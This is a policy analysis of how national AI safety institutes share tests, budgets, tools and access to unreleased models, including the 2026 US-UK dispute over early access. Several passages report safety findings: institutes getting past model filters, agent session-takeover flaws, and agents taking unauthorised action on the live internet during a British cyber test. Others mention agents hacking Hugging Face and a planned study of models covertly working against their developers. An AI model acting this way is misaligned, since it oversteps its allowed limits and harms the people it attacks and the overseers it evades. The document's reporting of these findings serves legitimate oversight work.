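Countries could agree to accept a common minimum set of tests and leave each government free to add its own. The minimum would stop developers from seeking out a lax evaluator, and the added tests would preserve some independent checks. A country could adopt stricter rules without persuading the others.

The compromise gives up part of the saving. In the earlier example with three jurisdictions, the developer paid €2.6 million when the other two each made it repeat half the tests, and €1.6 million when all three accepted one set of results. If each government then added a different test costing €0.2 million, the total would be €2.2 million, still €0.4 million less than under the present arrangement. If the common tests missed 20% of dangers and the extra tests together caught 40% of those, the share of dangers missed would fall to 12%.

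Governments could easily add so many tests to the common minimum that the savings disappeared. To prevent this, they might agree that each extra test must cover a danger or a method that the minimum does not, such as a jailbreak in the national language. A second government could rerun a common test only if it had a specific reason to doubt the result. The extra tests should also run at the same time as the common ones, to avoid further delay.

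The minimum would also need to rise over time, or it would become the kind of standard that Downs and colleagues describe, which countries meet easily because it requires little of them. National tests could supply the improvements. If a Japanese test kept finding dangers that the common tests had missed, the other countries could add it to the minimum at the next revision, and Japan could use its own budget to try new tests.

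## Sharing staff, money, tools and computing power between institutes

A common minimum with extra national tests needs institutes that can build and run both, and most institutes are small. Much of the cost comes before anyone tests a model. Suppose the forty practice networks for the break-in test cost £1 million to design and debug, and adapting a finished copy costs an institute £50,000. Ten institutes would spend £10 million in total if each built its own networks, but £1.45 million if one built them and the other nine adapted copies. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which Microsoft funded, gives such economies of scale as one of the main reasons for having the Network.

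Institutes find it harder to get specialists than funding. UK AISI says its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A small institute in a country without a leading AI company will struggle to hire such people, but it can use the tests and software they build.

### Budgets, staff and mandates

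The British institute has by far the largest publicly known budget of any member. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. If the government spread that evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year. DSIT says the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models.

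Figures for most other members are older. In October 2024, CSIS found that a typical member had about $10 million a year and that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff.

| Member | Resources | Home and mandate |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £60m a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120m announced in 2026; over 100 technical staff | Science ministry; tests models, does research and awards grants |
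| EU | About 50 staff expected in the AI Office's safety unit (2024) | European Commission; also enforces the AI Act |
| US | Extra $47.7m requested for 2025, partly for other AI work | NIST; tests models and writes guidance |
| Canada | C$50m over an unstated period (2024) | Research, testing and guidance |
| France | Staff of four existing public bodies; one of them, Inria, has a €13.5m research programme (2026) | Coordinates the four bodies and supports regulators |
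| Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Still hiring in 2024 | A government IT agency in Japan, a university in Singapore, a public research institute in South Korea |
| Australia, Kenya | Neither had said by October 2024 whether it would set up an institute; Australia has since announced one | Not yet settled in 2024 |

*Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (LaLIST, 2026) describes the French programme, and most of the 2024 figures come from CSIS. At the exchange rate CSIS used, the British budget of £60 million is about $78 million, nearly eight times what a typical member had in 2024. A smaller budget limits which tests an institute can afford. Running the break-in test with the largest token budget could cost up to $200,000 per model, which is 2% of a $10 million annual budget but about 0.3% of the British one.

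### What the institutes share

Testing software is the easiest thing to share, because an institute loses nothing when another one copies it. Britain publishes its platform, Inspect, as open-source code, and Singapore offers Moonshot. DSIT calls Inspect "an international reference point for AI evaluations", although it is judging its own institute's work. The Network used both platforms in its 2024 pilot.

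Shared software is difficult to keep up to date because models and agent tools change quickly. An institute that relies on Inspect depends on the British team to fix the features it needs. If Britain stopped maintaining the code, other institutes could continue it themselves, but they would need engineers. France plans to build its own evaluation software and hardware, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026). Some of this work will duplicate Inspect and Moonshot, but it could also help someone notice a fault that affects every institute using the British code.

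Test questions are as cheap to copy as software, but they become less useful as they spread because they may end up in a model's training data. Institutes also have a selfish reason to keep their tests private. Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence* reported that Bruno Sportisse, head of the French research institute Inria, argued that developers become interested in talking to evaluators who have their own private tests. An institute that gave its best tests to nine others would lose some of that bargaining power. Yet Inria belongs to France's institute, INESIA, which plans to create test data on the most serious risks and may share its work with the other institutes. One compromise would be to share questions only after replacing them with new ones.

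Translations of public benchmarks raise fewer problems, and members already pool them in the joint tests, but they are hard to check. A British team that does not read Malay cannot tell whether a translator has replaced "forge" with a harmless word, so a country where the language is spoken has to supply reviewers as well as translations.

CSIS suggested starting with staff exchanges because they looked cheap, and *Safer together* calls them crucial for passing on knowledge. In April 2024 the British and American institutes said they would explore exchanging staff, which falls well short of a regular programme. An institute with 25 employees that lends one person for a year loses 4% of its staff, and probably someone it can't replace. A visitor may also be unable to do the most useful work. While the American export-control directive of June 2026 applied, a British visitor in Washington could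 not have accessed two of Anthropic's models. The joint tests offered a less demanding substitute, since teams in different countries compared code and read transcripts together without anyone moving.

Pooling money has been difficult. At the Network's first meeting in November 2024, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, but they made separate commitments rather than paying into a shared fund. The American contribution was to come from USAID, the foreign-aid agency, which the Trump administration began dismantling two months later.

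The British institute alone runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the total at over £27 million for some 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, roughly a fifth. The arrangement raises money that governments might not provide, but it means a developer helps pay for research that may expose faults in its own products. The fund also leaves small institutes to pay for their own testing.

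Computing power is the most unevenly distributed resource among the institutes. UK AISI says it has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It could lend other institutes time on those machines, which would help them test models that anyone can download but would do little for closed models, which run on servers that the developer controls or rents. To test closed models, an institute needs the developer's permission and either money or free credits. In the joint exercises, members mostly avoided this problem by having one institute run the models while others checked the answers.

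### Who pays and who benefits

Institutes can free-ride on shared tools, meaning they use them without helping to pay. If a set of cyber tests costs £1 million and is worth £1.5 million to Britain and £0.2 million to each of the other nine members, Britain will build it alone and the rest can use it for nothing. This does Britain little harm, because Kenya's use of the code doesn't add to the cost of writing it and makes Kenyan results easier to compare with British ones.

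The damage comes from tests that nobody builds. Suppose a set of tests in several African and Asian languages also costs £1 million and is worth £0.2 million to each of six members. The tests would be worth £1.2 million in total, but no member will pay £1 million for a benefit of £0.2 million, and each has a reason to wait for the others. If each paid about £167,000, all six would gain. Without an arrangement like this, the Network will tend to have the tests its richest members want.

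A large contributor can gain influence in return. CSIS wanted the United States to lead the Network partly because the resulting practices would mostly affect American companies. It also proposed giving more say to members that invest more. This would reward effort, but it would give the least influence to the countries whose languages and concerns existing tests cover poorly.

Cooperation is meant to save staff time, but it also uses it. Ten members would need 45 agreements if every pair negotiated its own. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, warn that members with different priorities and abilities may settle for the least that all of them can accept. They also note that the British institute, as the best funded, had played a central supporting role across the Network's projects. Britain has since become the Network's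 official coordinator.

That leaves the Network exposed to British politics. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that ministers created the British institute without legislation and that its mandate changed twice in 15 months. DSIT's 2025 plan provided only enough money to maintain current operations. The Treasury added £120 million a year later, but ministers can also withdraw funding at short notice.

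### The American institute becomes CAISI

A change of government can alter a partner institute's priorities, as it did in the United States. CSIS reported that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies asked Congress in October 2024 to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law by the end of the year. Congress did not act in time. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard American companies against burdensome regulation by other governments.

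Cooperation continued that December, when CAISI hosted the Network in San Diego, and CAISI's draft on benchmark testing became the basis for much of the Network's guidance. But NIST (2026) said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, whose members include the European AI Office, which enforces some of the foreign rules that CAISI is supposed to resist. The two can still agree on how to count a successful break-in, but the AI Office has less reason than before to let CAISI do any of its testing.

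The United States did not take part in the third joint exercise, which began a month after the change, although the timing alone does not prove a connection. A law might not have prevented any of this, since a new administration can redirect an agency that Congress has authorised, but it would have made the change slower and more visible.

### Proposals for organising the Network

Three proposals from 2024 tried to give the Network more structure. All three predate CAISI.

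| | CSIS | Adan and colleagues | *Safer together* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | More say for members that contribute more, probably the US and UK | Small secretariat with permanent seats, probably for the US and UK, and one to three rotating seats | Secretariat that rotates, stays in one country or sits inside a body such as the OECD |
| Membership | New members first show that they can contribute | Core, associate and observer members | Regional groups can represent several countries |
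| Division of labour | By strengths, as institutes mature | Working groups of interested members | Specialisation, without relying too heavily on any partner |
| Money | Larger contributions earn influence | Voluntary at first, perhaps by formula later | An international host could collect shares based on GDP |

A secretariat would organise meetings and keep joint projects going, so that they depend less on whichever institute has spare staff. *Safer together* describes the risks of three types of secretariat. A rotating one would lose institutional knowledge and change priorities with every host. A permanent one in a single country could favour that country. An international organisation could offer steadier funding and legal immunity, but it might move too slowly and focus less on the most advanced models, and companies might find it harder to give it access.

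Britain's role as coordinator most resembles a permanent secretariat in one country, except that Britain pays for it. The experience with CAISI is a reason not to tie leadership closely to size. Under the CSIS formula, the United States would have been one of the Network's leaders seven months before its institute changed direction. Two hosts, such as Britain and Singapore, would cost more to coordinate but could keep the work going if one of them lost interest.

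Adan and colleagues would also divide members into tiers. Countries with established institutes would vote and have access to everything the Network shares. Associates would join working groups without voting, while companies and outside experts could take part in particular projects as observers. They suggest that China could be an associate, or individual Chinese research centres could be observers, which would allow some cooperation without giving them access to every shared resource. Under this system, Kenya, a founding member, might have lost its vote because it had no institute when they wrote, even though few other members could check a test in Swahili. The CSIS requirement that new members prove their ability to contribute could exclude similar countries if "ability" means a large technical team.

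National politics also complicates a joint budget. Contributions based on GDP would make the United States one of the largest payers, and a government that dislikes global AI rules is unlikely to want to pay that share. The members would also have to decide whether France should pay separately or through the EU. A voluntary fund for one project at a time, such as the language tests in the example above, would be easier to agree on.

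The fourth idea is to appoint a lead institute for each risk or language. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice lists four main risks from advanced models: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation. If all ten members tested for all four, they would run 40 testing programmes, compared with four if each risk had one lead. In 2024, CSIS thought it was too early to assign such roles because most institutes were only months old. *Safer together* warns that political tension could end the cooperation and leave members without expertise they had given up. Appointing a lead and a backup for each risk would take eight programmes, still 80% fewer than 40, and the backup could check the lead's work.

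Relying on one institute to lead testing in a language is less risky than relying on one to lead testing for a danger. If Japan left, the other members would lose their best source on how safeguards work in Japanese. If the only institute with a serious biological testing team left, every member would immediately lose the ability to assess biological dangers well.

### What a small institute should do first

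In *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?* (2026), according to the AI Security Institute's summary, INESIA advises institutes to start with light tests once they know which decision the tests will inform and who will make it. They should go deeper only where the light tests find something, and state clearly what the tests leave out.

Suppose an institute with 25 staff has no power to delay a foreign model's release, but its country's health ministry is choosing a chatbot for the public. A full break-in test would be expensive and might change nothing. A few dozen prompts in the national language could show whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice. If several answers are dangerous, the institute can run a larger test with human graders before the ministry signs a contract.

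Light tests are much better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. A model that breaks into a practice network with a small token budget has shown a dangerous ability, but one that fails might still succeed with twenty times as many tokens. A small institute should therefore avoid telling its government that a model is safe based only on a light test, and should ask whether a larger partner has tested it properly.

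INESIA follows some of its own advice. It brings together four existing French bodies instead of hiring a new staff. One of them, the national measurement laboratory LNE (2025), had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. One of the eleven projects in INESIA's plan for 2026 and 2027 is to supply tools to the French regulators that apply the AI Act, so it knows who will use some of its work. But LeMagIT found no public dates for the most important results, which makes it hard for foreign partners to plan around them.

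### When one institute has to trust another

Institutes can share testing software and questions before they agree on standards. If Canada's AI safety institute runs a British test itself, its staff can see every answer and change whatever they dislike. They need to trust only that the code works as intended, and they can inspect the code to check.

When institutes divide up the testing, each has to act on scores it did not measure. If Britain tests a model for cyber offence so that Canada can spend its money on testing for manipulation, Canada needs to know which version of the model the British team tested, how hard the team tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how it counted success. Without common rules on those points, Canada would have to redo much of the work, and the division of labour would save little.

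Canada could check Britain's result by rerunning a sample, but a small sample would reveal only large errors. If Canada repeated 40 of 400 break-in attempts on a model that succeeds about a third of the time, chance alone could put the two scores around 15 percentage points apart. The rerun would probably reveal a gap as wide as 33% versus 52%, but it would usually miss an error of six or seven points, like the one in Singapore's maths score in the pilot. Reading a sample of the British logs would reveal more of these smaller errors, if Britain had kept the logs and was willing to share them.

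## Sharing unreleased models and sensitive findings across borders

Britain can't freely send Canada the logs of a hacking test, because they may describe an American company's unreleased model and record attacks that would work on real computers. An institute can share its own software with anyone, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and it may lose that access if it is careless with what it learns.

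### What a test before release requires

Evaluators need at least two versions of a model: one without the training that makes it refuse, for measuring dangerous abilities, and the version customers will use, for measuring the safeguards. The agreements that CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 let developers supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

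Evaluators also need technical detail. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can get saved copies of a model from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will also examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, which it couldn't determine by typing questions into a chat window.

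The EU's Code of Practice recommends at least twenty business days for testing. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before general release, reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Short tests miss things that a model does only sometimes. In April the British institute tried a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The preview was the first model to finish, and it did so in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If its true success rate was 30%, evaluators with time for one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and those with time for three would have had a 34% chance of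 seeing no successes.

### Voluntary agreements and who can end them

In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to develop safety tests together. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda giving the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda are not legally binding and that the American institute planned to work with the British one on feedback to the companies. Anthropic had already let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June.

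Later tests produced findings that developers could use. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, both institutes attacked the filters around Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found several ways past them, after which Anthropic changed the filters' design. CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could, in some conditions, let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Such free expert help gives developers a reason to keep volunteering, but these cases don't show that either government would have relied on the other's tests instead of its own.

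The terms can also change with the government. CAISI has renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

The British government has no legal power to make developers share a model. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The government also said in a written answer in January 2026 that it does not give ongoing updates on which models the institute is testing. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell when a developer stops cooperating.

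A developer's own government can also end access, by request or by order. The June 2026 export-control directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was an order, and Anthropic blocked both models for all customers to be sure of keeping foreign nationals out. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the government cited national security and a jailbreak in which a user asked Fable to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that rival models could do the same work.

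The government lifted the directive on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing it. The British institute had tested both models before their release, a minister told the House of Lords, so the order came too late to prevent those tests. The EU, however, had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House.

The AI Office has legal powers that the British institute lacks, but they apply only to models that companies offer in the EU. If the US government bars foreigners from a model and the AI Office demands access to it, the developer can satisfy both by not offering the model in the EU.

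### The dispute of September and October 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without first giving it to the British institute. No developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TNW. Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked for the delay.

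On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*). Three days later Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

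De Zoete's letter to Byrne that month confirmed that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes his explanation that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute talked to Anthropic daily and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The letter makes it seem less likely that Anthropic was singling out Britain. But the institute's work depends on American companies making an exception for it, and Anthropic did not make one in this case.

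On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received the models. Mint quotes the official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But the British institute had tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the government had not applied it consistently.

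Washington had some reason for caution. A model that can find thousands of software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and every extra group of testers is another place it could leak from. Testing can also go wrong. In July the British institute ran a cyber test on models set up in ways that customers can't buy. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

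The British government argued that AI risks cross borders and that no country can deal with them alone. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the British institute had more capacity than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such cases, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. TNW adds that a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access could look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

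The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives bring it about, NDTV Profit reported.

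Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days between the two press reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days, counting from Anthropic's release of the model on 1 September. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

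### Relying on another country's tests

Britain could in principle have used American test results while it waited, but the purpose of the American review was to secure American systems first. During the wait, American agencies could look for weaknesses in their own networks, while British hospitals and ministries could not. Even reassuring American results would not have shown whether British systems were safe.

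Britain would also have struggled to judge the quality of the review. The administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, and organisations on both the left and right have asked it to, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). CAISI, whose work Britain would have relied on, has about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

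The order of the reviews affects how much time evaluators get and when the model can launch. Suppose American agencies take the full 30 days and the developer releases the model on day 31. If British evaluators have to wait for the Americans to finish, they get no time before release. Giving them four weeks after the American review would push the launch to day 59. If the two teams worked at the same time, both could finish within 30 days.

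Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain. But that law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations, unless it had required developers to give access to all their models before selling any in Britain. A developer might leave the British market in response to such a requirement.

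Other members of the Network have even less leverage. A South Korean official told MLex that the US government's control over the release of models such as Mythos has caused unease among the leading institutes. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but it did not get Mythos 5.1. If Canada or Kenya had planned to rely on British tests of Mythos 5.1, they would have lost that source despite having no dispute of their own.

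Access just before release may come too late. Inc. Russia reports that the British institute warned the prime minister, in a letter on 30 November, that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*, which favours strong American controls, notes the same gap in the June directive, which covered Mythos 5 but would have left a company's foreign employees free to use a stronger model that the government had not heard of.

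### What institutes should tell each other

An institute that gets access then has to decide who may see its findings. In 2025, Thurnherr proposed a method for the British and American institutes, which had more direct access to developers than other members did. Under this method, if information would be useful to share, the institute considers whether it contains sensitive research or a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. The institute should share the information with the whole Network if both answers are no, and should not if either is yes. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it should decide case by case.

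| Category | Information | Main benefit | Main risk | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of AI incidents | Other institutes become useful partners sooner | Low | The whole Network |
| "Gray area" | Unfinished research; detailed test methods; forecasts; results on models already on sale | Members agree on what current models can do | A leak shows criminals how to draw out dangerous abilities; developers object | Decided case by case |
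| "High trust" | Unreleased models and results on them; weights and other trade secrets; detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers | Early warning | Theft, help to rival states, loss of developers' cooperation | Not the Network for now; perhaps a trusted ally |

Sharing with more institutes makes a leak more likely. If each institute has a 2% chance of leaking a file in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 4% when two institutes hold it and 18% when ten do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cites unauthorised access to Mythos as evidence that serious security incidents can happen whether or not a company has released a model.

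Results on unreleased models are also commercially sensitive. Competitors would like to know how good the next model is, and so would investors, since two of the leading American companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. A developer that suspects a leak can stop inviting the institute.

Thurnherr's proposal treated Britain and the United States as insiders deciding what to tell everyone else, but in September 2026 the US government treated Britain as one of the outsiders. Thurnherr did warn that the categories would need frequent revision and that the two institutes might lose their advantage. Thurnherr also concedes that the categories are too broad, because the sensitivity of results can vary greatly by subject.

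In its 2026 post, Canada's institute distinguished between an evaluation's methods, which can be shared, and dangerous material such as successful jailbreaks, which should be withheld. For the break-in test, that would mean publishing the goal, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the token limit, but not the attacks that worked. This is more practical than deciding whether to share a whole report, because a dangerous transcript is no reason to withhold a harmless scoring rule from the same evaluation.

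The two approaches conflict over detailed methods. Thurnherr puts these methods in the gray area because they can include the tasks and techniques that bring out dangerous abilities. A foreign government needs the same tasks and techniques to check a score.

### Secrecy and checking

If country A reports that a new model succeeded in 33% of its attempts at the break-in test, country B should, before using the result, ask what could have made the score wrong.

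| Possible fault | What B needs to see | What could happen if it leaked |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring program missed correct answers | The program and a sample of answers | Little, once A has changed the secret strings |
| Some practice networks were broken | The network files | Developers could train on them, which would spoil the test |
| The prompts were weak or the token limit too low | The prompts and the scores at several limits | Attackers could copy the best prompts |
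| The model cheated | Full transcripts | Attackers could copy methods that work on real networks |

An institute could safely publish only its score, but other institutes would have to take it on trust. The maths test in the Network's 2024 pilot shows the risk, because the institutes found the cause of Singapore's low score only after sharing code and reading answers together. If the institute publishes everything, others can check the result thoroughly, but nobody can rely on the same test for the next model.

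How long material stays dangerous depends on the subject, so a single rule on disclosure would be too strict for some tests and too loose for others. A jailbreak is most useful to criminals before the developer fixes it, so an institute might safely share one soon after the fix, provided it doesn't work on other companies' models. Practice networks become safe to publish once the evaluators have replaced them. Correct instructions for making a biological weapon stay dangerous indefinitely, and a transcript that proves a model can write them contains the instructions.

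### Ways to check a result without publishing it

Tiered disclosure gives each reader only what they need. A could publish its method and score, show partner institutes a sample of the test, and give the developer the full findings to fix the model. B should choose the sample, because A might otherwise pick the networks where its work was best. Before B chooses, A could publish a cryptographic hash of the forty networks, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. B would then know that A had not repaired or swapped a network after the test.

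If B picks ten networks and makes ten attempts on each, its score could differ from A's score on the same ten by about 13 percentage points through chance alone. The check would therefore expose most large errors, but not small ones. A would then have to retire those ten networks and build replacements, which would cost about £250,000 at the earlier example's price of £1 million for forty. Institutes could afford this for an important model, but not for every request from every partner.

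Audited summaries cost less because only the auditor sees the dangerous material. B receives the score, a description of the method and the auditor's statement that A followed it. Chemical regulators already rely on inspections in a similar way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's accreditation service could certify testing firms against requirements that the AI Security Institute helps to write. They want to build a British industry, but foreign governments could use the same certificates if they trusted the accreditor.

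An audit can't show that A tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, so the summary should also give scores at several token limits.

For the most dangerous subjects, institutes could share a secure facility where visitors read transcripts and run tests but can't take anything away. Visitors would need to read only a sample of the transcripts. If A had scored 5% of its 400 attempts wrongly, a visitor who read 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Such a facility protects the findings well, but it would not have exempted foreign visitors from the June directive.

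The last option is to let a trusted partner do the testing. On 30 November, Andy Burnham said Britain was opening up its institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). This is probably the best offer a small institute will get. The smaller institute would not need its own secure servers or an agreement with each developer, and fewer people would handle the model.

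A country that relies on Britain for test results would be exposed to the weaknesses in Britain's own position. A developer or the American government could allow British testing on condition that Britain kept the results to itself. The British institute might also withhold a warning that a developer disputed, to protect its own access. Such a country should therefore ask in advance what Britain is free to tell it, and how soon.

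A second partner would reduce the risk. The EU's AI Office is the obvious candidate because it can demand access by law. But it is also a regulator, and developers may tell it less if they think it will use their answers to fine them. If both partners depend on American companies, they could also lose access on the same day, as Britain and the EU did in June.

The case for combining these methods is strongest for models that have just gone on sale, because their developers have fewer secrets left to protect and an institute can buy ordinary access even if nobody offers more. Partners could exchange audited summaries by default, ask for a sample when a score looks odd, and send someone to read transcripts only if the sample raised doubts. Before a model is released, most institutes will have to rely on whatever a partner can tell them.

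An institute that loses all access can still test models that anyone can download. The security experts who opposed the June directive wrote that such models from China were only months behind the best American ones. Testing a downloadable model would give at most a few months' notice of what many attackers will be able to do, and would reveal little about the safeguards on a closed product. But any other institute could download the same model and repeat the test without permission.
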